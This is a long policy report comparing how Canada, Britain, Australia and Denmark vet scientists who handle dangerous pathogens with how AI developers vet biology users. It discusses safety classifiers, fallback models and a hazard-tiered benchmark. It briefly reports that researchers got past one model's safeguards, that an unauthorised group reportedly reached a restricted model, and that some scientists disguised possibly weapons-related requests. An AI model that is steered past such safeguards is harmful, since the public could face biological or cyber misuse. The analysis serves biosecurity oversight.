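Canada requires a check on individuals for only some of these pathogens, called *security-sensitive biological agents*. It takes them mainly from an export control list kept by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates such controls. They include the human pathogens on that list in Risk Group 3 or 4, with a few exceptions such as rabies virus, and the listed toxins above a set quantity. People who work with smaller amounts of a toxin do not need a clearance, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Biosecurity* page.

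If the microbiologist wants to work with anthrax in Toronto, she has to supply far more personal information than the FBI's form appears to require. She lists her addresses, employers and places of study for the past five years, and any trip of more than 90 days. She also gives details of her spouse and of anyone with whom a marriage or similar relationship ended in that period. Because she is not Canadian, she must get police record checks from every place she has lived in those five years, wherever the authorities provide them. The American check seems to draw on few foreign criminal records apart from Canada's.

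Officials then check her criminal record, police files and credit history, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service assesses her. The minister must issue the clearance unless the applicant poses an "undue risk". A Canadian official can weigh the seriousness and date of an old conviction for tax fraud, which would automatically bar an American applicant. The official also considers whether someone could induce her to do harm, which is presumably why the check covers her credit history.

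The Canadian test is more sensible than a fixed list of disqualifications, but it gives officials more room to be unfair. They may count it against an applicant that she has associated with someone they reasonably suspect of involvement in the activities the test covers. If the minister refuses her a clearance, she has 30 days to ask the same minister to reconsider. Unless the refusal is reversed or was based on false or inaccurate information, she cannot get a clearance for five years. An institution that loses its licence is better protected, because it can have the decision reviewed by three experts, one of whom it chooses.

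A clearance lasts up to five years, depending on how much risk the minister thinks the holder poses. During that time, the holder must personally report any criminal conviction, whereas the FBI receives automatic notice of arrests.

Canada has largely solved the problem of unlisted organisms for institutions, which need a licence to work with a new pathogen if it is dangerous enough, even if nobody has listed it. But the people who work with it need a security clearance only if it counts as something on the Australia Group's list. The minister could partly close this gap by attaching conditions to a particular licence.

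In March 2026 Canada's Parliament also extended the Act to cover some information. A new section will bar people who do not work with security-sensitive agents from obtaining "sensitive information" about those agents, except as regulations allow. As of June 2026 the section had not taken effect, and regulations still had to define "sensitive information". Another pending provision will require licence applicants to disclose foreign funding and anyone who controls them from abroad.

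### The United Kingdom: notify first, exclude if necessary

Britain's security rules are in Part 7 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. The occupier of a laboratory must notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using any pathogen or toxin on the Act's list, but does not have to wait for permission. Failing to notify is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, according to guidance from ProtectUK, a police counter-terrorism service.

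The police can then ask how the laboratory secures its agents, order improvements and, with two working days' notice, enter the premises. An officer of at least the rank of inspector can demand a list of everyone with access, including their dates of birth, addresses and nationalities. After the laboratory supplies the list, only the people on it may have access. The laboratory can propose more people, but each normally has to wait 30 days, which gives the authorities time to look into them.

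The Home Secretary can order the laboratory to keep out a named person if he or she believes this is necessary for national security. That person can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission. The Commission applies the principles of judicial review, so it considers whether the decision was lawful and reasonable rather than deciding afresh whether the person is dangerous.

A British scientist under this scheme therefore never receives a clearance, but can work because nobody has objected. This spares most people a long form, and there are no automatic bars that exclude harmless applicants. The government can also act on intelligence that would never appear in a criminal record. But if the police don't ask for a list, or don't look into the names within 30 days, a dangerous person can start work without anyone having considered the risk.

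The list is in Schedule 5 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. It includes the viruses that cause dengue, polio and rabies, and several bacteria that cause food poisoning, none of which are American select agents. The Home Secretary may add an agent only if terrorists could use it to endanger life or seriously harm health, and both Houses of Parliament must approve. Most of the amendments were made in a single revision in April 2007.

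The same revision replaced the notes that define what the list covers. Like the American rules, Schedule 5 covers listed organisms that remain dangerous after modification, and genetic material that can produce them. It also covers any genetic sequence from a listed microorganism if the sequence makes another living thing more able to cause serious harm. The Act would therefore cover an otherwise harmless, unlisted bacterium carrying such a sequence, but not an unlisted virus that scientists had made more dangerous without using anything from a listed microorganism. Britain regulates genetic modification in laboratories separately, under health and safety law.

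### Australia: checking people who see the records

A 2006 review by Australia's governments found that existing rules covered the safety of biological agents but did little about their security, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *SSBA* (2026). The scheme that followed divides security-sensitive biological agents into two tiers. Regulation began in January 2009 for Tier 1 and January 2010 for Tier 2, according to the University of New England's *Security Sensitive Biological Agents (SSBAs)*.

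AusCheck, a government service, coordinates the background check, which compares a person's criminal record with a list of relevant offences and looks for links to terrorism, politically motivated violence or other high-risk groups. According to the Australian Centre for Disease Control, everyone who handles a Tier 1 agent, enters a facility that handles one or has access to sensitive information about one must have the check. For Tier 2 agents, the check is only recommended.

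Regulations published by the Australian Government (2024) define sensitive information as a laboratory's storage records, risk assessments and risk management plans for an agent, and any other information it holds that could compromise the agent's security if disclosed. An office worker who maintains the inventory may therefore need the check even if they never handle the agent. The definition covers information about how to find or steal the agent, not general scientific knowledge about how the organism causes disease.

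Australia avoids some duplication by exempting people who already hold certain national security clearances. It also lets a new laboratory's first staff start before their screening results arrive, provided they meet the other requirements and apply promptly. This seems a practical way to staff a new laboratory, but it gives some people access before the government knows whether they have links to terrorism.

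### Denmark: equipment and technology

Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, part of the national public health institute, Statens Serum Institut (SSI), licenses the possession, use and storage of controlled materials. SSI's *Centre for Biosecurity & Biopreparedness* describes the governing law of June 2008 as covering "biological substances, delivery systems and related materials". A company that holds no dangerous organism could therefore still need a licence for process equipment that might help someone make a weapon.

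It is less clear how far the licences cover knowledge. SSI includes technology among the controlled items. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) also tells its staff, in *Biosecurity*, that biosecurity means preventing the theft or misuse of knowledge as well as materials. But a licence for possession, use and storage suits a fermenter or a set of drawings much better than something a scientist remembers.

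Denmark's strictest control on knowledge appears to come from the European Union's export rules. According to DTU guidelines, "technology" in those rules means knowledge, including documents, know-how and assistance, so researchers must consider whether an article or a foreign collaboration needs authorisation. The rules mainly cover knowledge that leaves the EU, and they do not require a Danish scientist to obtain a licence before learning something in Denmark.

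To get permission under Denmark's 2008 law, a company needs an approved security officer and an approved application, according to DTU. Madsen (2021) writes in *Biosecurity in Denmark* that the system rests on hard law, but that most of the work is encouraging good norms in institutions and companies. This emphasis on norms is closer to the culture of responsibility that American advisory bodies preferred in 2009 than to the US Army's reliability program.

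### The regimes compared

| | What the rules control | Who is vetted | Who vets | How often | Research outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 listed agents and toxins | Institutions outside government and everyone with access | FBI, plus the institution for Tier 1 | At least every three years, with alerts between | Not covered, except through conditions on federal funding |
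| Canada | Human pathogens in Risk Groups 2 to 4, and toxins | People who enter areas with security-sensitive agents, unless escorted | Health minister, using police and intelligence checks | At least every five years | Covered by licences, but mostly not by clearances |
| United Kingdom (Part 7) | Pathogens and toxins in Schedule 5 | People on lists that the police request | Police and Home Secretary | No fixed cycle | Covered only if it involves harmful sequences from listed agents |
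| Australia | Agents in two tiers | People with access to Tier 1 agents, facilities or sensitive information | AusCheck | The check must be current, and employers report new relevant convictions | Not covered by this scheme |
| Denmark | Specified biological substances, delivery systems and related materials | The institution's security officer | Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness | The centre supervises licence holders and can revoke a licence | Some equipment and technology covered |

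### When a cleared scientist moves abroad

A scientist can usually take her clearance to a new job in the same country, as she can in the United States. Canada asks for a signed statement that she needs access to the new facility. In Australia, a new employer can use the result of her existing check if she consents, but must decide for itself whether to authorise her, because training differs between laboratories.

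None of these approvals carries over to another country. The Canadian regulations have no provision for accepting an American approval, and Australia accepts only Australian clearances in place of its check. If the microbiologist moves from Boston to Toronto, she starts again, and if she returns to the United States after her American approval has lapsed, she needs a new FBI check. Britain has no such clearance, so if she moves there, her new employer may only have to submit her name and wait 30 days.

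A refusal in one country is more likely than an approval to affect an application in another. Canadian officials must consider whether another country has refused, suspended or revoked an equivalent clearance, and why. Suppose the United States had refused an applicant because she had recently used marijuana, which is legal in Canada. The Canadian official would have to consider the refusal but could decide that it did not matter. Countries that apply different tests have good reason not to accept each other's decisions automatically. They also cannot easily share the secret files on which some decisions depend.

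For short visits, Canada allows someone without a clearance to enter under continuous supervision by a cleared person, who may escort only one visitor at a time. The American rules expressly bar such a visitor from handling the agent, but current Canadian law does not. A pending amendment will require a clearance for anyone who enters to handle the agent. Another will let the minister exempt a person for up to a year in urgent circumstances, which could help if an outbreak required a foreign expert. The minister would have to report each exemption to parliamentary committees within 30 days.

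An AI company with users in many countries therefore cannot rely on any international clearance for biologists. It would have to interpret each country's checks separately or do its own.

### Evidence on how well the regimes work

According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, the GAO's 2017 report on high-containment laboratories suggested that the American program could learn from countries, such as the United Kingdom, that give their inspectors more outside expert advice. A former CDC official they interviewed agreed, because inspectors often struggle to keep up with the newest research. Drawing partly on the GAO, they also concluded that the United Kingdom and Canada deal better with uncertain and extreme risks. They thought Canada's system was particularly good, though probably far from perfect.

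The text of the Canadian Act supports that judgement. Britain's Part 7 relies on a list much as the American rules do, so it does not support the judgement, and Britain's advantage more likely comes from health and safety law. The judgement compares how governments designed their systems and does not show that Canadian or British laboratories have fewer thefts or accidents.

The Public Health Agency of Canada explained that the 2026 amendments would lower the threshold for reporting incidents to prevent underreporting. A low incident count under the old rules would therefore have been poor evidence of safety.

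Denmark has an unusual record of laboratory security from before its 2008 law. *Biosecurity in Scandinavia* surveyed laboratories across the Nordic countries when they had no formal security standards or legislation. The survey included visits to 22 Danish facilities with 94 laboratories, where external security was partly in place. Auditing the same facilities again would be about the best available test of what the law changed, though it would measure precautions rather than attacks prevented.

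There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the checks in Britain's and Australia's schemes have kept dangerous people out. No one appears to have compared the burden on research across these countries either, using the kind of measurement Dias and colleagues attempted for the United States.

In 2009, a researcher stole Ebola genetic material from Canada's national laboratory, six years before Canada began to require clearances. He seems only to have wanted to save himself work, so he would probably have passed today's background check. Preventing a similar theft would depend on the laboratory's inventory and on colleagues noticing what the researcher was packing.

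## How AI developers vet biology users today

Suppose the microbiologist in Boston, who has FBI approval, wants an AI model to help her plan experiments for an anthrax vaccine. No government office grants permission for that. Each developer decides which biologists to trust. OpenAI's published terms do not mention select agent approval, so hers may do little to help her get access.

OpenAI vets organisations, then either relaxes the restrictions on its ordinary models for them or gives them a separate model for the life sciences. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. The public version, Fable, passes biology research questions to a less capable model. The restricted version, Mythos, answers them for scientists who have passed Anthropic's vetting.

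### OpenAI's terms for research organisations

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI turned on stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page that appears to date from around that time, says the standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

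OpenAI's special access program was for select institutions that already had a service agreement with the company, and they applied through their account representative. OpenAI reviewed each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still blocked anything associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI kept monitoring for abuse. The program helped large customers, but scientists whose employers had no contract with OpenAI had no representative to apply through.

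A more formal scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, seems to be its successor. It covers OpenAI's mainline models, the general ones the public also uses. The application form and contract are on one page, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The page mentions a model released in April 2026, so its current version dates from that month or later.

The microbiologist's university has to apply, through someone with authority to sign for it. OpenAI wants proof of that person's identity and connection to the university, and a research purpose that fits the university's mission. It can ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards. The university must also tell OpenAI if anything on the application form changes.

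Once approved, the university may use the program only for the activities in its application. A wide range of activities is acceptable, including vaccine and drug development, clinical and public health work, analysis of biological data, biosafety, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", presumably the research an investor does before buying into a biotechnology company. OpenAI seems to approve a kind of work, whereas a select agent registration names the organism and the rooms.

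The part of the contract closest to the pathogen rules concerns insider threats. The person who signs must tick a box to confirm that the organisation has

- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as anonymous channels;
- basic controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for staff with special privileges, and background checks "where appropriate";
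- a named person who handles insider threats and oversees use of the program.

The organisation must also notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms.

That named person has much the same job as a Responsible Official, including the duty to report on his or her own employer. But a Responsible Official works under regulations backed by federal inspections, while OpenAI's terms do not provide for inspections. The company can demand paperwork, but otherwise it relies on what the organisation tells it. In effect, OpenAI vets the organisation and trusts it to vet its own researchers, and the words "where appropriate" let the organisation decide whether to check anyone's background at all.

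The penalties are those of a commercial contract. False information is a material breach. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and can impose new conditions for keeping it. If someone breaks the terms using the organisation's credentials and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation must cover the cost, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. That liability may give a university's lawyers more reason than the tick boxes do to pay attention to who has the password.

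The power to suspend access immediately is reasonable, because a company that suspects misuse should not have to wait for a hearing. But the terms include no appeal procedure or deadline for a decision, and OpenAI can change them by posting a new version online with reasonable notice. A laboratory that plans a three-year project around the model therefore risks losing access or facing new terms partway through.

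### GPT-Rosalind

On 16 April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model specifically for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model that reviews literature, interprets genetic sequences, plans experiments and uses scientific databases. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Although specialised for scientific work, GPT-Rosalind is still a general language model in the sense used here, because people work with it in text.

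OpenAI first offered its Rosalind model as a research preview, only to qualified business customers in the United States. Applicants go through what OpenAI calls a qualification and safety review. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed computing environment. On 11 September 2026 the company ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. These organisations also get newer Rosalind models as they come out.

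OpenAI's own tests give some idea of the capabilities it restricts. With Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, it tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of those experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at writing new sequences. Using the best of ten overstates the model's performance relative to the experts unless they also had ten attempts. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as finding papers and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's general models, on six of the eleven tasks.

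So on the other five tasks, the general model did at least as well as GPT-Rosalind. These tests measure ordinary research skill rather than how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and a small average difference could still hide a large one on a dangerous task. But they suggest that OpenAI could not contain the risk just by restricting GPT-Rosalind. It also has to control what its general models will answer, and vetted organisations then need a way around those controls, which the biology research scheme provides.

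OpenAI lets anyone use its free plugin for Codex, the company's coding tool. The plugin connects a model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The databases are public anyway, so vetting the plugin's users would achieve little.

The route into the program is also a sales channel. OpenAI's life sciences team and three management consultancies, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, help organisations find uses for GPT-Rosalind and install it. A company that earns money from each approved applicant has a reason to approve them, but it also has a strong reason to avoid becoming known as the supplier of a bioterrorist. These motives rarely conflict when the applicant is a large drug company with an established safety department, and are more likely to conflict when it is a small, little-known start-up.

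### Rosalind Biodefense

In May 2026 OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, a program for people who build defences against biological threats. OpenAI pays for their access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them get started on projects such as detecting outbreaks early, modelling epidemics and screening DNA orders. Academic groups, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and companies with a public mission can apply. The program was open to applicants worldwide from the start, four months before ordinary customers outside the United States could apply for the model.

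Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, builds software that screens synthetic DNA orders by what the sequences do, including new designs that resemble no listed sequence. A cautious public model might obstruct this kind of defensive work because the software has to recognise dangerous sequences.

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind at the same time to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. It named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying possible treatments and vaccines for new threats, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model to help screen altered enzymes. It also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines and was then working on an Ebola outbreak.

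These institutions are easy to trust because they have security staff, public missions and, in several cases, long experience with dangerous pathogens. The program is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a capable team without such a record.

### How Anthropic reroutes biology questions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was available to everyone, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable's safeguards would stop ordinary users from asking about sensitive biological capabilities. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests, including many harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined its filter.

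When the safety classifier detects a protected biology task, an Opus model that is less capable in biology answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. The substitute was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. The technology site VKTR reported that users would see a message when Opus 4.8 took over.

A fallback is less disruptive than a refusal because a student who accidentally triggers the classifier by asking how cells divide still gets an answer, probably a good one. VKTR also reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that figure covers all users and includes the cybersecurity safeguards. Most users were presumably not asking about biology, so a working biologist would have triggered the classifier much more often.

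Anthropic said it was cautious because its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, including capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. Its examples of dual use were live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules that separate protected from permitted content, which they call the classifier's *constitution*, and had described harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research requests.

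Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests towards the harmful end. The classifier is meant to block all harmful and dual-use requests, plus a *safety margin* of requests that are very likely benign. The August revision narrowed this margin but kept dual-use requests blocked.

In August, Anthropic said that in its own tests the revision had cut biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85 percent. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described a cut of the same size in how often the safeguards interrupt benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be accurate if such requests made up nearly all the earlier fallbacks, but the September wording makes it clearer that research scientists were not the main beneficiaries.

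Neither announcement gives the number of harmful requests that the classifier misses. The only published indication of how well the new version catches them is the word "generally". The 85 percent cut in fallbacks is evidence of convenience but almost no evidence of security, since a classifier that never flagged anything would cut fallbacks by 100 percent.

The change was a large improvement for people who need to interpret a lab result or revise for an exam. Doctors and nurses also get more help with clinical work. Microbiologists gain much less, because Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

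Rerouting protects people only if the substitute model is noticeably less helpful to an attacker, and that gap may not last. *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes results for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common early step in making a drug. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent, better than Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released a few weeks before it. This is only one skill, and it is useful for medicine, but Anthropic has already changed the substitute once, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If it continues to use newer Opus models, they will need strong biology safeguards of their own.

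### The Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it planned to let some biomedical researchers use a model of that class without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, VKTR reported. By September the plan was called the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic described it more cautiously, saying that participants would use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stayed on. A later company summary, which appears beside the August announcement, describes "a refined set of safeguards" that is more permissive for biology. So Anthropic apparently loosens the biology filter for vetted scientists rather than removing it.

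Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so passing the vetting only changes what the filter lets through. Anthropic can presumably widen or withdraw a scientist's permission without building anything new. The disadvantage is that the safeguard depends on controlling who uses the account. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group that had reportedly got into what it called Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of its launch.

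Vetted scientists get access to valuable capabilities. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 ordinary open-source design software and asked it to design proteins that would bind to 12 targets. Two outside organisations then made and tested the proteins. Nearly half of the designs worked, while Anthropic says 10 to 15 percent is typical in the field. Before releasing the model, Anthropic tested whether it could help make chemical or biological weapons, partly through an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in its own policy, and it kept the existing restrictions.

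In early September the program had its first participants, all from US organisations, and Anthropic expected to open enrolment soon. By November 2026 life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2, the newest version. The program also offers versions of Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models, with looser biology safeguards. These are probably more useful to many laboratories than access to the top model, since the ordinary versions of Opus and Sonnet have filters too.

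Anthropic verifies scientists in another program that gives no such access. It has offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institution fills in a verification form and can then add the rest of the group. But Anthropic said when it announced the offer that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models, so verification through this program would not give the microbiologist access to Mythos.

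### Monitoring after access

Vetting does not exempt users from monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Many companies dislike this because a question about an unpatented drug can be a trade secret. Anthropic lets certain cybersecurity customers with existing zero-data-retention agreements keep them for Mythos 5.2, but the page lists no similar exception for biologists.

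Its longer-term answer is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data on its own cloud servers, where automated monitoring runs on it. According to Anthropic, the customer's own staff by default handle anything that needs human review. This protects trade secrets, and an employer can often tell whether a strange request fits a real project. But the first person to read a worrying conversation may be a colleague of whoever wrote it, and may be reluctant to report it.

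Records matter because a single request often reveals little. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several researchers whose work might have contributed to biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests made through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to disguise the purpose of their work. One scientist reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying a virus.

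Anthropic's account met some scepticism, according to a Reuters story that NDTV ran as *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*. Some caution is fair, because the company was judging intentions from conversations, and scientists apply for grants to modify viruses for ordinary reasons. Even on a sceptical reading, the case shows a weakness in vetting organisations. These users seem to have been working scientists who reached the model through an intermediary platform, and an AI developer can approve such a platform without learning anything about the people who use it.

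The Reuters story also points to a conflict of interest that the pathogen regulators do not have in the same form. Anthropic now has a biology laboratory in the San Francisco area and has said that it will start drug programs. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, and Anthropic says it will work on diseases that other companies find unprofitable. Even so, Anthropic will be deciding which drug developers may use its best biology model while it develops drugs itself, so an applicant it rejects could reasonably question the reason.

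### The US government's part in Anthropic's program

Axios reported in June that Anthropic would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, at first for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Within weeks, export controls forced Anthropic to make it unavailable. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Anthropic said the restrictions came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that other models could find the same flaw.

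On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Anthropic then had to work with officials on extending access to other partners in the US and abroad. None of this concerned biology, but biologists who rely on Mythos use the same model as the cyberdefenders, so a government decision about hacking could interrupt vaccine research.

Anthropic says it developed the biology program in partnership with the US government and that they enrolled the first participants together. In September it was also coordinating with the government on admitting organisations outside the United States. OpenAI describes less close involvement. In its biodefence announcement, the government is mainly a customer, and also a partner in testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models.

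Anthropic's announcements do not explain what officials do in the biology program. They might advise on the rules, suggest trustworthy laboratories, or check each applicant against government records. If officials check names against criminal and intelligence databases, the program already has some of what the FBI check provides. If they only advise on the rules, Anthropic still relies mostly on information that applicants and their employers choose to supply.

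### Google DeepMind and models trained on biological data

Google DeepMind also vets users for advanced capabilities. The three developers' programs mostly cover general language models. Many biological AI models come from university groups and small companies that lack the account representatives and security departments to run a scheme like OpenAI's. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a framework for these models that matches access controls to the risk each model poses.

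This approach is attractive because most biological models need little or no control. Suppose one university group builds a model that improves enzymes for washing powder, and another builds one that can predict which changes would help a virus evade immunity. With controls matched to risk, the first group could let anyone use its model, while the second would check who its users were and what they wanted it for. Requiring these checks for both models would waste the first group's time, while requiring them for neither might help an attacker.

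The difficult step is the first one, judging a model's risk before choosing the controls. The developers know their model best, but they may have no training in biosecurity and usually want people to use their work. Scientists also find new uses for a model after its release. Developers can then tighten the controls if they have kept the model on their own servers, but they cannot take back an open-weight model.

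Anthropic applies a similar idea within a single model. Anyone can ask Fable about a blood test, but virology questions go to Opus unless the user is a scientist who has completed the verification program.

### What the companies have not published

The published documents are detailed enough to compare what the programs offer.

| Program | Who can apply | What a successful applicant gets | Where |
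|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's special access program | Select institutions with an OpenAI contract | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | No country limit stated |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work | No country limit stated |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations that pass OpenAI's review | A specialised life sciences model | United States from April 2026, worldwide from September |
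| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defensive tools | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | Worldwide from May 2026 |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | US organisations only in September 2026 |

It is much harder to judge how strict the programs are. OpenAI and Anthropic name some customers and partners, but their announcements do not include the number of applicants, how many were admitted or what share were refused. They also do not report how often either company has suspended a vetted user, or how many 24-hour notices OpenAI has received.

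The criteria are also vague on the most important points. OpenAI requires a "clear public benefit" for GPT-Rosalind but does not explain how its reviewers weigh a project's benefit against its danger. The announcements also don't state who the reviewers are or whether they include biologists. The microbiologist couldn't tell from the announcements whether her anthrax project would qualify.

Outside scrutiny has focused on the models. OpenAI works with external groups that test its models before release, and Anthropic commissioned two organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Those tests can show whether a filter works, but not whether a company's staff would notice a false affiliation on an application form. Neither company's announcements describe an independent audit of its vetting. An auditor could submit invented applications and count how many were approved.

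Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how reviewers detect dishonest applicants would help others avoid detection. But publishing totals would reveal very little. Even the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates anthrax, publishes how many people the FBI restricted each year, why, and how many appealed.

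## Whether a list of agents could decide what AI may help with

The most direct way to copy the pathogen rules would be to hand AI developers the list of select agents and have their models withhold help with anything on it from people who have not passed a check. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Governments know which agents are most dangerous and have listed them.
2. A developer can recognise requests for help with those agents.
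3. Restricting that help would remove most of the risk that AI adds.
4. The restriction would cost little, because few people have a good reason to ask.

Governments know a lot about the agents on the list, but they listed them to decide who may keep dangerous samples. SARS-CoV-2 is not on the list because too many hospitals had to handle it, but that is no reason for a model to help someone make it deadlier. The listing criteria also don't consider how much easier advice would make an agent to misuse, and for some very deadly agents the difference can be small.

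A computer can easily recognise an organism's name, but it has more trouble working out which organism a scientist means when the text says only "our strain" or refers to a paper. Biologists also disagree about where one species of microbe ends and another begins. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite thirteen documented cases by 2016 in which uncertainty over what counted as a select agent led to the destruction of microbial collections. A filter may have only a sentence or two to judge from, while the people in those cases had the organism itself.

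### Three requests that a list handles badly

Suppose a doctor in a rural hospital suspects plague and asks a model which antibiotic to give while she waits for laboratory results. Her question names a Tier 1 agent, so a strict name-based gate blocks it, and the patient may get worse while she looks elsewhere for an answer. She has no select agent approval because she has never needed it, and the 2024 exposure reports suggest that many people with urgent questions about listed agents also lack approval for the same reason.

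The pathogen rules deal with this by exempting clinical laboratories that come across a listed agent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call this one of the less reasonable exemptions, because an unregistered laboratory could hold a Tier 1 agent for a time without proper protection. A developer could similarly exempt questions about treatment, but its filter would then have to identify each question's purpose, which the name of the agent does not reveal.

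Suppose someone asks how to alter an unlisted animal virus so that it spreads between people. A gate that checks only for listed names would let the request through. The developer could add that virus to its list, but this would also block vets and vaccine researchers, and other unlisted viruses would still get through. Blocking all questions about modifying viruses would shut out gene therapy companies, which routinely modify them to carry treatments into cells. Access has to depend on what the change would do, much as Canadian law requires a licence to make a new organism if it would be sufficiently dangerous.

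A brewer, a vaccine manufacturer or an attacker might ask how to scale up a laboratory culture without losing yield, and none of them would have to name an organism. A longer list would not help, because the question contains nothing for it to match. Only the rest of the conversation or the project behind the question might distinguish the attacker.

### BioTIER: sorting requests by hazard

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, start from what an answer could contribute to. Their benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote them, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. Some name no agent, so that a model cannot do well just by spotting keywords.

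The benchmark has three tiers. It separately marks questions about select agents in the two hazardous ones.

| Tier | Content | Questions | About select agents | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | Narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | 82 (33%) | Nobody, except researchers testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | 92 (62%) | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
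| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and general questions about risky subjects | 144 | Not marked | Everyone |

These counts are evidence against the claim that restricting help with listed agents would remove most of the risk. Even a gate that recognised every select agent would miss two-thirds of the questions in the most dangerous tier. It would catch a larger share of the middle tier, nearly two-thirds. In agriculture, all nine questions in the benchmark's theme on medium-impact pathogens concern select agents, but none of the eleven in its high-impact theme does.

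The specialists chose questions to cover the subject, including at least two for each select agent. They did not weight the questions by how likely an attacker is to ask them or how many people might die, so the two-thirds figure does not estimate how much real danger a list would miss. A few questions about smallpox might matter more than dozens of others. But the specialists did find plenty of very hazardous help that is unrelated to the list.

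The benchmark puts general questions about symptoms, vaccines and treatments in the tier that models should always answer, so the doctor would get her answer. Verification matters in the middle tier. Marshall and colleagues suggest that developers could use the select agent marking to restrict some content involving "high-consequence" select agents even for verified researchers.

How much this would restrict scientists depends on which agents count as high-consequence. Verified scientists would get answers to only 57 of the 149 middle-tier questions if all the agents counted, and would lose answers to 18 if only Tier 1 agents did. Either version would shut out the microbiologist in Boston, whom the government has cleared to handle anthrax. It would make more sense for developers to ask for proof of that clearance before answering questions about high-consequence agents.

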